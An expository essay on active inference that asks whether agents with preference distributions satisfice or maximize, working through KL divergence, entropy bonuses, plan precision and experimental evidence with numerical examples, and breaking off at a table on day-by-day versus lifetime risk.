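# Do agents with preference distributions satisfice rather than maximize?

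## What is a preference distribution, and what do maximizing and satisficing mean?

Active inference is a theory of how brains and other agents perceive, plan and act. It came out of neuroscience, largely from the work of Karl Friston and colleagues at University College London, and researchers now also use it to design simulated agents and robots. An active inference agent's goal is a preferred probability distribution over outcomes, whereas most theories of choice treat a goal as a quantity where more is better, such as money, reward or utility. By the theory's standard, the agent acts well when the distribution of outcomes it expects roughly matches the one it prefers.

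Some people infer that such an agent seeks enough rather than the most, and that an artificial agent of this kind would be safer than one that maximizes reward. The terms used in this inference come from decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, where they have fairly exact meanings.

### Maximizing expected utility

The standard account of rational choice is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means to one's ends. It needs a utility function, which gives every consequence a number, and a probability for each consequence of each option. The expected utility of an option a is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

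EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

A maximizer takes the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose someone selling a house can accept $16,000 today or hold an auction that will fetch either $25,000 or $10,000, with equal chances. If utility equals dollars, the auction is worth $17,500 on average, so the maximizer holds it.

Utility need not be dollars, though. A seller who must have $15,000 to buy the next house might assign a utility of 0 to a price of $10,000, a utility of 10 to $16,000 and a utility of 11 to $25,000. The auction then has an average utility of 5.5, while the sure offer has a utility of 10, so a seller following the same maximizing rule takes the money today. The rule specifies only how to combine the utilities, not what the person cares about, so it is surprisingly hard to prove from behaviour that somebody is not a maximizer.

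### Simon's alternative

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found no evidence that people do, or can do, such calculations when facing complicated choices. The paper offers a simpler scheme, in which the chooser classes each outcome as satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0). The dividing line is called the aspiration level, which might be $15,000 for the house seller. The chooser then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. When options come up one at a time, the chooser takes the first that qualifies.

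Under this scheme, the seller accepts the $16,000 because the auction could end at $10,000. The seller doesn't have to estimate the odds or decide how much better $25,000 would be. The same method can save a lot of work in chess, where a sequence of sixteen moves from the middle of a game allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. When Simon tried it on two middle-game positions, looking for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

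In his 1978 Nobel lecture in economics, Simon credited the 1955 paper and a second one from 1956 with the first formal steps towards this theory. He also described satisficing, his name for a way of choosing in which an agent forms an aspiration about how good an option to expect, searches, and stops at the first option that meets it.

In the 1955 paper, Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both prices were very satisfactory. He gives two replies. The seller may never face both offers together, because buyers arrive in sequence and each wants an answer before the next one arrives. Or the two bins may be a rough approximation of a utility curve that climbs steeply and then nearly levels off. Both replies are consistent with the seller preferring the larger sum, so the seller may well rank prices above the aspiration level even though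 the bins leave that ranking out.

The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon noted that this narrows the satisfactory options towards a single one, since a chooser who keeps succeeding keeps raising the level. He went further in his Nobel lecture, allowing that in the long run, choice with an adapting aspiration level might be equivalent to optimal choice, once the resources used in searching are counted.

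Even a threshold that looks fixed is weak evidence of satisficing. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out the acceptance price for a seller who maximizes the expected sale price. Today's acceptance price should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing well afterwards. For example, a seller might have three days left and get one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $16,000 or $19,000, with no way to go back to an offer after refusing it.

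- On the last day the seller must take whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average.
- On the second day the seller should therefore accept $16,000 or $19,000 and refuse $10,000. Standing at the start of that day is worth (15,000 + 16,000 + 19,000) / 3, or about $16,667.
- On the first day the seller should refuse $16,000 and accept only $19,000.

An onlooker would see a seller who has an aspiration level, accepts the first offer that meets it, and lowers it as time runs out, but the seller is maximizing throughout. Unlike Simon's ordinary seller, this one has the nearly complete information about the distribution of future offers needed to compute the right level, which real sellers lack.

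### Three properties under one name

So "satisficing" covers several properties, and an agent can have one of them without the others. Three matter for the question about active inference.

One is indifference among acceptable options. Everything above the threshold counts the same, so an agent offered two acceptable options side by side, at no cost, has no reason to pick the better. Simon's division of outcomes into two bins implies this indifference, but most of the choosers he describes don't show it. The seller in his appendix who receives several good offers on one day takes the highest. The philosopher Michael Slote, in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), quotes a later paper in which Simon has firms choose the best of the known alternatives that meet their aspiration level.

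Another is that past some amount, more of a good thing adds nothing or does harm. Slote defends a strong version of this, in which a person knowingly turns down something better. In one example, an office worker who is neither hungry nor full could take a free snack from a nearby refrigerator and would enjoy it. The worker isn't dieting or busy, but leaves the snack alone because they are fine as they are. Slote's example with larger stakes comes from fairy tales, where someone with a single wish asks only for enough money to live comfortably, and keeps to that request even when offered more.

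Critics replied that such people may be maximizing something subtler than pleasure or wealth. The wisher might fear that too much money corrupts, for instance. Slote grants that some wishers think this way but denies that all of them must. That seems right, but it also means that we cannot tell which kind of wisher someone is just from the fact that they decline more money.

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes above a threshold gains nothing by overshooting it, so indifference is easy to confuse with having no use for excess. But an agent can have no use for excess without being indifferent. A warm-blooded animal has no use for a body temperature of 40°C, yet it strongly prefers 37°C to 35°C and may use a great deal of energy to stay at its best temperature.

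Another property is limited effort, where the chooser ranks all the options and would prefer a better one, but stops because looking further takes time, money or computation. This is closest to Simon's original concern. Slote deliberately excludes it, since the house seller in the lectures accepts a good price for reasons other than finding haggling tiresome. We can detect limited effort by letting the agent search and act without using any of these resources and seeing whether it still stops. An agent that stopped only to save effort will go further each time the effort required is reduced.

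### A goal as a distribution

An active inference agent has an internal model of how actions lead to states and what it can expect to observe in each state. It uses this model to infer the current state and to predict what would happen under each plan, which is a sequence of actions it is considering. (In the active inference literature, a plan is called a "policy", which elsewhere means a rule giving the probability of each action.) For each plan, the agent therefore has a predicted distribution, Q, over future states or observations.

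The agent's preferences are a second distribution, C, over the same outcomes. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) motivate this by survival: an organism has to keep its sensations within a hospitable range, and humans are born preferring a body temperature around 37°C and certain ranges of oxygen and glucose. A high probability under C means that the agent strongly prefers an outcome, not that it thinks the outcome is likely given the world as it is.

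Notation has obscured this point, because much of the literature uses P for both the agent's preferences and the probabilities in its model of the world. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) traces several hidden inconsistencies to this double use and separates a "forecast" distribution (Q) from a "target" distribution (C).

C can take any shape. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, put simulated agents in a nine-square grid with the goal in one corner. Some agents had a hard goal, with nearly all the probability on the goal square, while others had a soft goal, which spread the probability over the squares according to their distance from the goal. The designer chooses where to put the probability and how tightly to concentrate it, and Torresan and colleagues remark that this choice has received hardly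 any attention in the literature.

### Entropy, KL divergence and expected free energy

Comparing Q with C takes two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is:

H(Q) = −Σ Q(o) ln Q(o)

If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. With two possible outcomes, the entropy is 0.325 if their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.693, if each has a probability of 50%.

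The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL[Q||C] = Σ Q(o) ln (Q(o) / C(o))

Suppose an agent prefers a warm room to a cold one, with C at 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold. One plan is to light a damp fire, and the agent predicts that this will leave the room warm with probability 0.6 and cold with probability 0.4. Then

KL[Q||C] = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311

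after rounding. The warm room contributes a negative term, because the plan delivers it less often than C would have it. The cold room more than makes up for that. The total is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals C, here at exactly 0.9 and 0.1. Order matters too: swapping Q and C in the formula gives 0.226. And if C gives an outcome probability zero while Q does not, the divergence is infinite, which is one reason why a designer setting a hard goal leaves a sliver of probability on the other outcomes.

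In active inference this divergence goes by the name of risk, which has nothing to do with the economist's variance of payoffs. Risk is one of the two parts of expected free energy, the quantity by which the agent scores a plan:

G = KL[Q||C] + ambiguity

Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state, averaged over the states it predicts. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in the dark, which reduces ambiguity because what one sees in a lit room depends reliably on what is there. Some versions of G also subtract a term for what the agent expects to learn about how its world works.

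Suppose the damp fire burns in a room with a perfect thermometer, so its ambiguity is zero and its G is 0.311. A second room has an electric heater that would leave the room warm with probability 0.9, matching C exactly, but the thermometer there is wrong one time in ten. The heater's risk is zero and its ambiguity is 0.325, the entropy of a 90/10 split, so its G is 0.325. The agent would choose the damp fire, which has a slightly lower G because of the better thermometer, even though the heater matches its preferences exactly.

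The agent's plan precision, γ, determines how strongly it acts on such a difference. The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−γG). With only these two plans, the damp fire gets 50.3% when γ is 1 and 80% when γ is 100. Some agents draw a plan at random from these probabilities. Others, including those that Da Costa and colleagues describe and those in the grid of nine squares, add up the probabilities of all the plans that recommend each next action, then take the action with the largest total. Such an agent is an optimizer in the plain sense that it always picks the top-scoring action. If it is also a satisficer, that must be because of what G rewards.

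The preferences C may be over states of the world (the room is warm) or over observations (the thermometer shows 21°C). Da Costa and colleagues treat the two corresponding forms of risk as approximately interchangeable under an assumption about the agent's inferences. Champion and colleagues, however, show that deriving all the usual versions of expected free energy from a single definition rules out arbitrary preferences over observations, since these must fit what states can produce under the agent's model. When the agent observes the state directly, the distinction disappears and ambiguity is zero, so these cases are the cleanest for comparing active inference with maximization.

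### Turning a reward into a preference distribution

Active inference, as Torresan and colleagues put it, tries to dispense with the notion of reward. Yet there is a standard way to get from a reward function R to a preference distribution. Raise e to the power of each outcome's reward, multiplied by a number β, and divide by the sum so that the probabilities add up to one:

C(o) = exp(βR(o)) / Σ exp(βR(o′))

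The number β is the preference sharpness. Suppose a cold room gives a reward of 0, a mild room 1 and a warm room 2.

| Outcome | Reward | C when β = 1 | C when β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | 9.0% | 0.005% |
| Mild | 1 | 24.5% | 0.67% |
| Warm | 2 | 66.5% | 99.33% |

Each extra point of reward multiplies an outcome's probability by e^β, about 2.7 in the first case and 148 in the second. At β = 0 the agent would prefer all three outcomes equally, and as β grows, the probability C gives the best outcome approaches 1. This sharpness, β, shapes the agent's preferences and is separate from plan precision, γ, which controls how consistently the agent picks plans that score well.

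Taking logarithms gives ln C(o) = βR(o) minus a constant, so any preference distribution without zeros also corresponds to a reward function. Da Costa and colleagues associate reward with a log probability of this kind. Because a reward can be rewritten as a preference distribution and vice versa, we can't tell from the notation alone whether an agent maximizes.

The same formula also applies to Simon's two categories, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. If the cold room has a reward of 0 and the mild and warm rooms each have a reward of 1, then at β = 5 the preference distribution assigns 0.3% to the cold room and 49.8% to each of the others. The mild and warm rooms are equally probable because their rewards are equal. The exponential preserves any ties and peaks in the reward but creates no new ties.

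### Two readings

The hopeful reading begins with the fact that KL divergence has a floor. A maximizer of money can always use more money, and therefore more of whatever helps to get it. Risk cannot fall below zero. Once an agent's predicted distribution equals its preference distribution, no plan can reduce the risk further, however much power or wealth the agent could acquire, and in that respect it has nothing more to want. The regulation of body temperature looks like the natural model, since an animal at 37°C does not go looking for further degrees. (The two thermometers already call for a qualification: a perfect match puts an end to risk, while ambiguity can still move the agent.)

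A sceptic could say that a preference distribution is just a reward function in other notation. The exponential keeps outcomes in the same order as the reward did, and a designer who badly wants the warm room will choose a C that puts nearly all the probability on it. This view has some support in practice. Torresan and colleagues report that researchers who place active inference agents in standard reinforcement learning tasks commonly treat the environment's reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. The fact that risk can't fall below zero may then offer little reassurance, because an agent that can never quite reach its preferred distribution always has some risk left to remove.

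Neither reading follows from the definitions given so far. Da Costa and colleagues list expected utility among the special cases of expected free energy, but they reach it only by dropping terms. One of those terms, the entropy of the predicted outcomes, bears directly on the dispute because risk depends on it as well as on how good the outcomes are.

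## How does matching a distribution differ from maximizing expected utility?

Risk is the average of ln(Q/C), and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference. Writing it out gives

KL[Q||C] = Σ Q(o) ln Q(o) − Σ Q(o) ln C(o) = −H[Q] − E[ln C]

where E stands for the average under the predicted distribution Q. E[ln C] has the same form as an expected utility, with ln C(o) as the utility of outcome o. Minimizing risk is therefore the same as maximizing

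E[ln C] + H[Q]

which is an expected utility plus a bonus for entropy. Other things being equal, the agent prefers plans that leave it less sure which outcome it will get.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, used this split to answer the common objection to active inference that if organisms try to avoid surprise, people should stay somewhere dull and predictable instead of visiting exhibitions. They argue that the entropy term favours a variety of outcomes, most strongly when the outcomes have similar utilities. They suggest that this is why people care more about variety when they buy a chocolate bar than when they buy a car.

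Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish the evidence objective, under which an agent maximizes E[ln C] alone, from the divergence objective, under which it minimizes the whole KL divergence, including the entropy term. In their numerical illustration, C had two peaks, centred on 1 and 4, and an optimizer could give Q any shape. Under the evidence objective, Q became a narrow spike at C's highest point, while under the divergence objective it matched both peaks almost exactly. Most agents have less freedom, because they can choose only among the distributions that their actions make possible.

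Millidge and colleagues also rearrange the formula to express the evidence objective as matching C while minimizing entropy. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't mean that a utility maximizer dislikes spread. If two outcomes have the same ln C, the maximizer is indifferent between getting one of them for certain and tossing a coin between them. Its predictions end up narrow only because it always chooses whatever is best.

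### A choice between two outcomes

Suppose there are two outcomes, A and B, and the preference distribution C assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. The agent observes the outcome directly, so there is no ambiguity, and it knows the probability of each outcome under each plan.

| Plan | E[ln C] | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | −0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| B for certain | −1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
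| 50% A, 50% B | −0.780 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| 70% A, 30% B | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 30% A, 70% B | −0.950 | 0.611 | 0.339 |

An agent with the evidence objective takes A for certain, which has the highest expected utility. An agent with the divergence objective takes the 70/30 lottery, even though it could have A for certain. If that lottery isn't available, it takes the coin toss. It would even choose the last lottery over a certain A, despite a 70% chance of getting the outcome it likes less.

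### Is this irrational?

Expected utility theory relies on the independence axiom. If you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z at the same odds. The chance of getting Z is the same either way, so only the difference between X and Y should matter.

The agent in the table breaks this rule. It prefers A to B, so if a coin toss gives it A on tails, the axiom implies that it should also want A on heads, and so get A for certain. But it prefers B on heads, because this lowers its risk from 0.357 to 0.087. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so it never makes a lottery worth more than its best prize, whereas entropy is nonlinear and can make a lottery worth more than every prize in it.

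Defenders of expected utility often explain apparent violations by describing the outcomes in more detail. For example, winning nothing after being nearly sure of a prize might count as a different outcome from just winning nothing, because it includes disappointment. That is harder to do here, because entropy is a property of the whole distribution. To account for it this way, we would have to let the utility of an outcome A depend on the lottery it came from, including whether it was certain, and a theory that allows this would rule out very few patterns of choice.

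The traditional worry about violating independence is that other people could exploit the agent. Suppose the agent owns A and also cares a little about money. It will pay a small fee to exchange A for the 70/30 lottery. If the lottery yields B, the agent will pay again to get A back, because it prefers A for certain to B for certain. Either way, it ends up with the A it started with and less money.

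An agent can avoid this trap by foreseeing the second exchange and never buying the lottery, or by committing in advance to keep whatever the lottery yields. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* argues that dropping the axiom does not make an agent irrational or exploitable. It draws partly on updateless decision theory, which studies agents that stick to the policy that looked best before they learned how things turned out. If our agent makes such a commitment, it must sometimes keep B while preferring A.

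Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, offers a narrower defence of entropy bonuses, which give artificial agents that learn from rewards an extra reward for varying their actions. Pitis keeps the independence axiom for chance, where the world determines the result, but not for choice, where the agent does. An agent that picks its own action at random could still do something else, and the bonus is the value of having that option.

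This argument doesn't support the entropy term in risk, because that term measures the spread of outcomes regardless of what causes it. Our agent gives a 70/30 lottery the same score whether a stranger runs it or the agent runs it itself.

Matching a distribution differs from risk aversion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the four major challenges to expected utility theory. People who are risk-averse in the ordinary sense value certainty, but our agent gives up a guaranteed A to get a wider spread of outcomes.

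Whether this is a fault depends on what C represents. If C measures how much better A is than B on a single occasion, then choosing a lottery over a guaranteed A looks like a mistake. If C specifies how often each outcome should happen, a mixture makes sense. For example, an animal might need to spend 70% of its day feeding and 30% resting, and feeding all day would be bad for it. Even so, the animal can feed and then rest, and be certain what it will be doing at noon, so the entropy of a single prediction is a poor measure of variety over time.

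### What ambiguity changes

When the agent sees the world through a sensor, ambiguity can cancel some or all of the entropy bonus. Observations can be uncertain because the state is uncertain or because the sensor is noisy. In symbols, H[Q] = I + ambiguity, where I is the amount of information the agent expects the observations to carry about the state. If C is a distribution over observations, then

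G = −E[ln C] − H[Q] + ambiguity = −E[ln C] − I

as Champion and colleagues prove. The bonus for spread has become a bonus for information, and spread that is only sensor noise earns nothing.

Let C again be 0.7 and 0.3, this time for two possible readings, A and B. Consider three plans:

- The reading is certain to be A. Risk is 0.357 and ambiguity is zero, so G is 0.357.
- A broken sensor shows A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, whatever the state. Risk is zero but ambiguity is 0.611, so G is 0.611.
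- The state itself varies 70/30, and an accurate sensor reports it. Risk and ambiguity are both zero, and so is G.

A perfect match is not always the best plan, as in the example of the heater with the unreliable thermometer. Here, the broken sensor matches perfectly but does worse than getting A for certain. An agent that minimized only risk would score the broken sensor and the accurate one equally.

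If C is a distribution over states instead, the full entropy bonus remains, and ambiguity is a separate penalty for visiting states that give unclear observations. The ideal Q(s) is then proportional to C(s) × exp(−ambiguity of s). Suppose the sensor reading is no better than a coin toss in state A but perfect in state B. This halves the weight on A, and the ideal split moves from 70/30 to about 54/46.

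*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) compares simulated agents in a T-shaped maze with informative cues. Agents that minimized expected free energy sought out the cues, while agents that maximized expected utility failed to use them and did worse.

That comparison is slightly unfair to utility maximizers. One that plans in advance how to respond to each possible cue will also go and look, because better information leads to better choices. An agent that minimizes G differs in that it counts information about the state in a plan's favour even when no later decision depends on it.

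### Small chances of bad outcomes

The order of Q and C in the KL divergence matters a lot for rare outcomes. If C gives a house fire a probability of one in a million and a plan carries a 1% chance of fire, the plan's risk is 0.082. If instead C gives some outcome a probability of 1% and the plan makes it happen one time in a million, the risk is only 0.010. Because the formula weights each outcome by Q, a plan adds a lot of risk by making an outcome much likelier than C does, and little by leaving out an outcome that C made only slightly probable.

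This is less cautious than it sounds. The penalty for a dispreferred outcome has no upper limit, but it grows slowly as the outcome becomes less preferred. If the designer makes fire a thousand times less preferred, at one in a billion, the penalty for the same 1% chance of fire is 0.151, less than twice what it was before.

The entropy bonus also makes the agent more tolerant of fire. If C gives fire a probability of one in a million, a 1% chance of fire lowers the utility term by 0.138, but the entropy of a 99/1 split offsets 0.056 of that. A utility maximizer with the same ln C would therefore give up more than the distribution matcher to avoid the danger. The distribution matcher even has a very slight reason to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of fire to no chance at all, because that is the probability C specifies. It is cautious about disasters because the designer gave them so little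 probability, and matching slightly weakens that caution.

### Lotteries for snacks

If people minimize a divergence, they should tend to choose the more varied of two gambles with equal expected utility. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015). Their participants were 20 university students in Salzburg, whom they had asked not to eat for at least three and a half hours.

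Each student rated 18 snacks, and the researchers kept the six in the middle of that student's ranking. In each of 300 trials, the student then chose between two lotteries, each with one to four possible snacks, all equally likely. At the end, the researchers picked one trial at random and played the chosen lottery for a real snack. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

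The researchers first used a regression to predict choices from the differences between the lotteries in expected utility, variance of utility and entropy. Across the group, both expected utility and entropy helped to predict choices, including in the trials with similar utilities. All 20 students leaned towards higher expected utility. Sixteen leaned towards higher entropy, 14 of them significantly, while three significantly avoided it.

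A regression that included entropy also beat one that left it out, after a penalty for the extra variable. The exceedance probability, here the probability that the model with entropy describes more people than the one without it, was 0.99. It was 0.92 when the analysis included only trials with similar utilities.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues then fitted an active inference model to each student's choices, once with the full KL divergence and once without its entropy term. When plan precision could vary between students, the full version fitted better for 15 of the 20, but one student accounts for about two thirds of the total difference in fit. When all students had the same plan precision, the two versions fitted about equally well overall.

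The most quoted result comes from trials in which the two versions' predictions differed: the full version gave one lottery at least a 70% chance of being chosen, and the version without entropy gave it 55% or less. Students chose that lottery 75% of the time, excluding two students who had no such trials. This is not a fully independent test, because the researchers had fitted both versions to the same set of choices.

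A control experiment with 19 people replaced the snacks with colours that the participants neither strongly liked nor disliked. They chose between sets of colours and then saw a square in one colour from the chosen set. Nobody could win anything, but people still tended to choose the sets with more colours, even after the researchers adjusted for preferences for particular colours.

### Entropy or a taste for variety?

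The simplest rival explanation is that people like variety, or like seeing more items on the screen. Every item in a lottery was equally likely, so the lottery's entropy was the logarithm of the number of items, and no analysis of these data can separate a preference for entropy from a preference for longer lists. A better test would offer four snacks on each side and change only the odds. Four equally likely snacks have an entropy of 1.386, while odds of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give 0.588. Someone who only likes longer lists would have no reason to prefer either side.

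The colour experiment has an ordinary explanation too. People saw a colour after every choice, so those who picked larger sets saw more variety. A utility maximizer who finds repetition boring would also choose larger sets. Schwartenbeck and colleagues grant that a utility model can accommodate such preferences if we add a bonus for novelty. They argue that the preference follows from active inference, whereas in utility theory it has to be added as a separate assumption. That is a fair point in favour of active inference as an explanation, but we can't tell from these choices which account is right.

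The experiment was also small, and it used snacks that each person liked about equally, which should make a modest entropy bonus easiest to detect. We can learn little from it about whether people would give up something they really wanted for a wider range of outcomes, as the agent with the 70/30 preference does.

### Later tests

Economists have since asked the related question of whether people will choose a mixture of two lotteries over either original. In *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose from continuous ranges of mixtures and found that many mixed in ways that were systematically inconsistent with expected utility. People who mixed more also tended to vary their answers when they faced the same choice repeatedly.

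Such behaviour need not come from a preference for mixtures, though. Adeney (2026) notes in *Motivating Mixtures* that people may instead have a definite favourite but choose noisily, or be unsure what they prefer. In a two-part experiment Adeney designed to tell these explanations apart, fewer than 15% of observations were consistent with convex preferences, under which a mixture of two equally good lotteries is at least as good as either one. An agent that minimizes a KL divergence has convex preferences, so this result counts against KL minimization as a general account of why people mix.

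In *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, Vidal, Damiani and colleagues (2025) studied a longer task. Participants bought apricots 10 or 20 times in a row, each time choosing among 20 suppliers of unknown quality. They could test samples using a fixed budget of coins, which averaged two, three or four per purchase. Most suppliers were good for 20 of the participants, and most were bad for another 20.

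In most conditions, the best strategy was to spend the same number of coins on every purchase. People varied their spending much more, which reduced their reward by about 3% on average. To explain this variation, Vidal and colleagues fitted a model that added three motives to expected reward: useful information, avoiding purchases without any samples, and entropy. Versions without the entropy term fitted poorly.

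The evidence for the divergence objective is indirect, however, because the entropy in this model is the spread of coins spent per purchase, while the objective concerns the spread of outcomes. The entropy term is also ambiguous. Maximizing the sum of reward and entropy gives choice probabilities that rise exponentially with reward, which is also the standard way to model someone who makes random errors. Without the term, the model has almost no randomness, so it would fit poorly whether people sought entropy or were just inconsistent.

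Vidal and colleagues reply that the variation had a pattern. For example, 84% of the purchases without samples happened while people still had coins, and people spent more after a cheap purchase than before one. This suggests they were planning, but people can save coins for later without wanting variety for its own sake.

Millidge and colleagues offer probability matching as further evidence. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time, although they would earn more by never choosing it. They take this to be what a divergence minimizer would do. But if the outcomes are reward and no reward, this explanation requires a rather odd preference for getting a reward exactly 82% of the time, because choosing the better option 90% of the time yields a reward with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A divergence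 minimizer that wanted a reward 90% of the time or more would choose the better option every time.

### Why seeking entropy is not satisficing

If the snack results hold up, they are evidence that people don't only maximize the utility of outcomes, but they also count against satisficing. A satisficer who considered all six middling snacks good enough, and was indifferent among acceptable options, would choose the more varied lottery about half the time. The students chose it 75% of the time when the two models disagreed, and they still leaned towards the snacks they liked better.

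The agent with C at 0.7 and 0.3 isn't indifferent either, since it ranks every possible lottery and has a single favourite. It does treat too high a probability of A as bad, because its score gets worse once that probability passes 70%. But this limits only how likely the better outcome should be, not how much money, food or warmth is enough. The entropy bonus also gives the agent no reason to save effort. It may work harder to arrange a 70/30 lottery than it would need to for a guaranteed A.

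In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva model people who randomize on purpose because the resulting mixture is the best one available according to their preferences over lotteries. These people are optimizing the probabilities of the outcomes, even though they may seem not to care which outcome they get.

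## Does the agent reproduce its preferred distribution or go for the peak?

The agent with C at 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B took a 70/30 lottery because one was available. Often there is no lottery, and the agent must choose between A and B. If it faces this choice many times, it could reproduce C by getting A 70% of the time, or go for C's peak by getting A every time. Which it does depends mainly on where randomness enters its decisions. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose again that the agent observes outcomes directly, so ambiguity is zero.

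### Taking the plan with the lowest score

Suppose one plan is certain to give A and another is certain to give B. A certain outcome has no entropy, so G is −ln C, which is 0.357 for A and 1.204 for B. An agent that chooses the plan with the lowest G will choose the one that gives A every time it faces this choice.

The agent still takes A every time when C is flatter. With preferences of 0.51 and 0.49, A has the lower score, 0.673 against 0.713. Millidge and colleagues note that the divergence and evidence objectives become identical when C has a very sharp peak. The two objectives also agree when every plan has a certain outcome, whatever the shape of C, because all plans then have zero entropy and the agent simply maximizes ln C.

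### Sampling a plan

Other agents draw a plan at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−γG). Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, started from the KL divergence between the states an agent can attain and the states it desires, and presented this kind of random choice as a natural consequence. When each plan has one certain outcome o, G is −ln C(o), so

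P(plan leading to o) ∝ exp(γ ln C(o)) = C(o)^γ

The agent's choices follow C raised to the power γ. The last column of the table shows how far the resulting mix of outcomes is from C.

| Plan precision γ | Share of A | KL divergence of the mix from C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.021 |
| 1 | 70% | 0 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.057 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.241 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.357 |

This agent reproduces C only at γ = 1. Below 1 its choices are too random, and above 1 they drift towards the peak. Following its own scores more closely can therefore take the agent further from the distribution it prefers. This happens because it scores each plan as if it were certain to follow that plan, ignoring the mix of outcomes that its sampling will produce.

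There is also no general reason to expect γ to be 1. In *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues, 2014), the agent infers γ as its confidence that it can reach its goals, so γ can change with the situation. The simulation study *As One and Many* describes agents with a second precision, α, which applies to the next action after the agent has added up the probabilities of its plans. A high α makes the agent always take the most probable action, and α = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If plans are one action long, the two precisions multiply, so setting both to 2 gives 97% A, the same as γ = 4 with α = 1. If C is computed from a reward and a preference sharpness β, we can infer only the product of β and γ from choices between guaranteed outcomes.

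### Several plans with the same outcome

Even with γ = 1, the agent doesn't reproduce its preferred distribution if some outcomes have more plans leading to them than others. Suppose there are two plans for B and one for A. The weights are 0.7 for the A plan and 0.3 for each B plan, so B now happens 0.6/1.3 = 46% of the time, although the agent's preferences haven't changed. With three plans for B, it happens 56% of the time, more often than A.

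Adding an entropy bonus to an agent's score produces the exponential rule, and here the bonus is for the entropy of the agent's plans. When each outcome has a single plan, variety in plans is the same as variety in outcomes. But if B has two plans, the agent also gets a bonus for alternating between them, a bonus that does not come from C.

Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, treat the problem in general form, for agents that maximize reward plus the entropy of their actions. One of their examples is an agent that builds molecules by adding fragments one at a time. If it can reach one molecule by adding the fragments in two orders, that molecule turns up twice as often as its reward warrants. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) gives the rule that the probability of an outcome is proportional to its intended weight multiplied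 by the number of paths to it.

The number of paths can grow quickly. On a grid, a square eight steps away in a straight line has one shortest route, while a square four steps across and four up has 70. An agent that liked both squares equally and sampled among the shortest routes would go to the second one 70 times as often. A higher γ reduces the effect of duplicates, but only by pushing the agent towards the peak. At γ = 4, a second plan for B raises its share from 3% to 6%, and B would need 30 plans to overtake A.

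Duplicate plans can also mislead agents that always take the action with the largest total probability across plans instead of sampling. If three plans for B share a first step, their weights add up to 0.9, compared with 0.7 for A. At γ = 1 the agent heads towards B every time, even though the plan for A has the lowest G.

Generative flow networks fix this by learning to divide probability among branching paths so that each outcome's total probability is proportional to its intended weight. Deleu and colleagues prove that an ordinary entropy-seeking agent will do the same in a deterministic environment if we correct its reward for the number of paths to each outcome. In the example with two plans for B, the correction halves the weight of each plan from 0.3 to 0.15, so B's total returns to 0.3.

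### Choosing the odds

Suppose instead that the agent can choose a randomizing policy, such as "take A with probability p and B otherwise", and that it scores the mixture as a whole. The 70/30 lottery is then available again and has zero risk, so the agent deliberately matches C by choosing p = 0.7. Extra plans for B make no difference, because the agent cares about the total probability of B and can divide it between the plans in any way. The agent doesn't need plan precision either, since it takes the policy with the lowest risk.

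An agent that samples can match C by accident, whereas one that chooses its own odds does so deliberately. The usual active inference agent can't choose its odds, because its plans are fixed sequences of actions that it scores one by one. Adding randomizing policies to its options would change its behaviour but not its preferences.

### One day or a lifetime

If the agent makes many choices, "matching C" can mean two things. Suppose A and B are places where it can spend the day. We could take the predictions the agent makes on the first morning for each day, compare each one with C, and average the results. Or we could compare C with the share of days the agent spends in each place over one long life.

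| Habit | Average risk, day by day | Risk of lifetime shares |
|---|---|---|
| A every day | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Seven days at A, then three at B, repeated | 0.611 | 0 |
| Toss a new 70/30 coin each morning | 0 | 0 |
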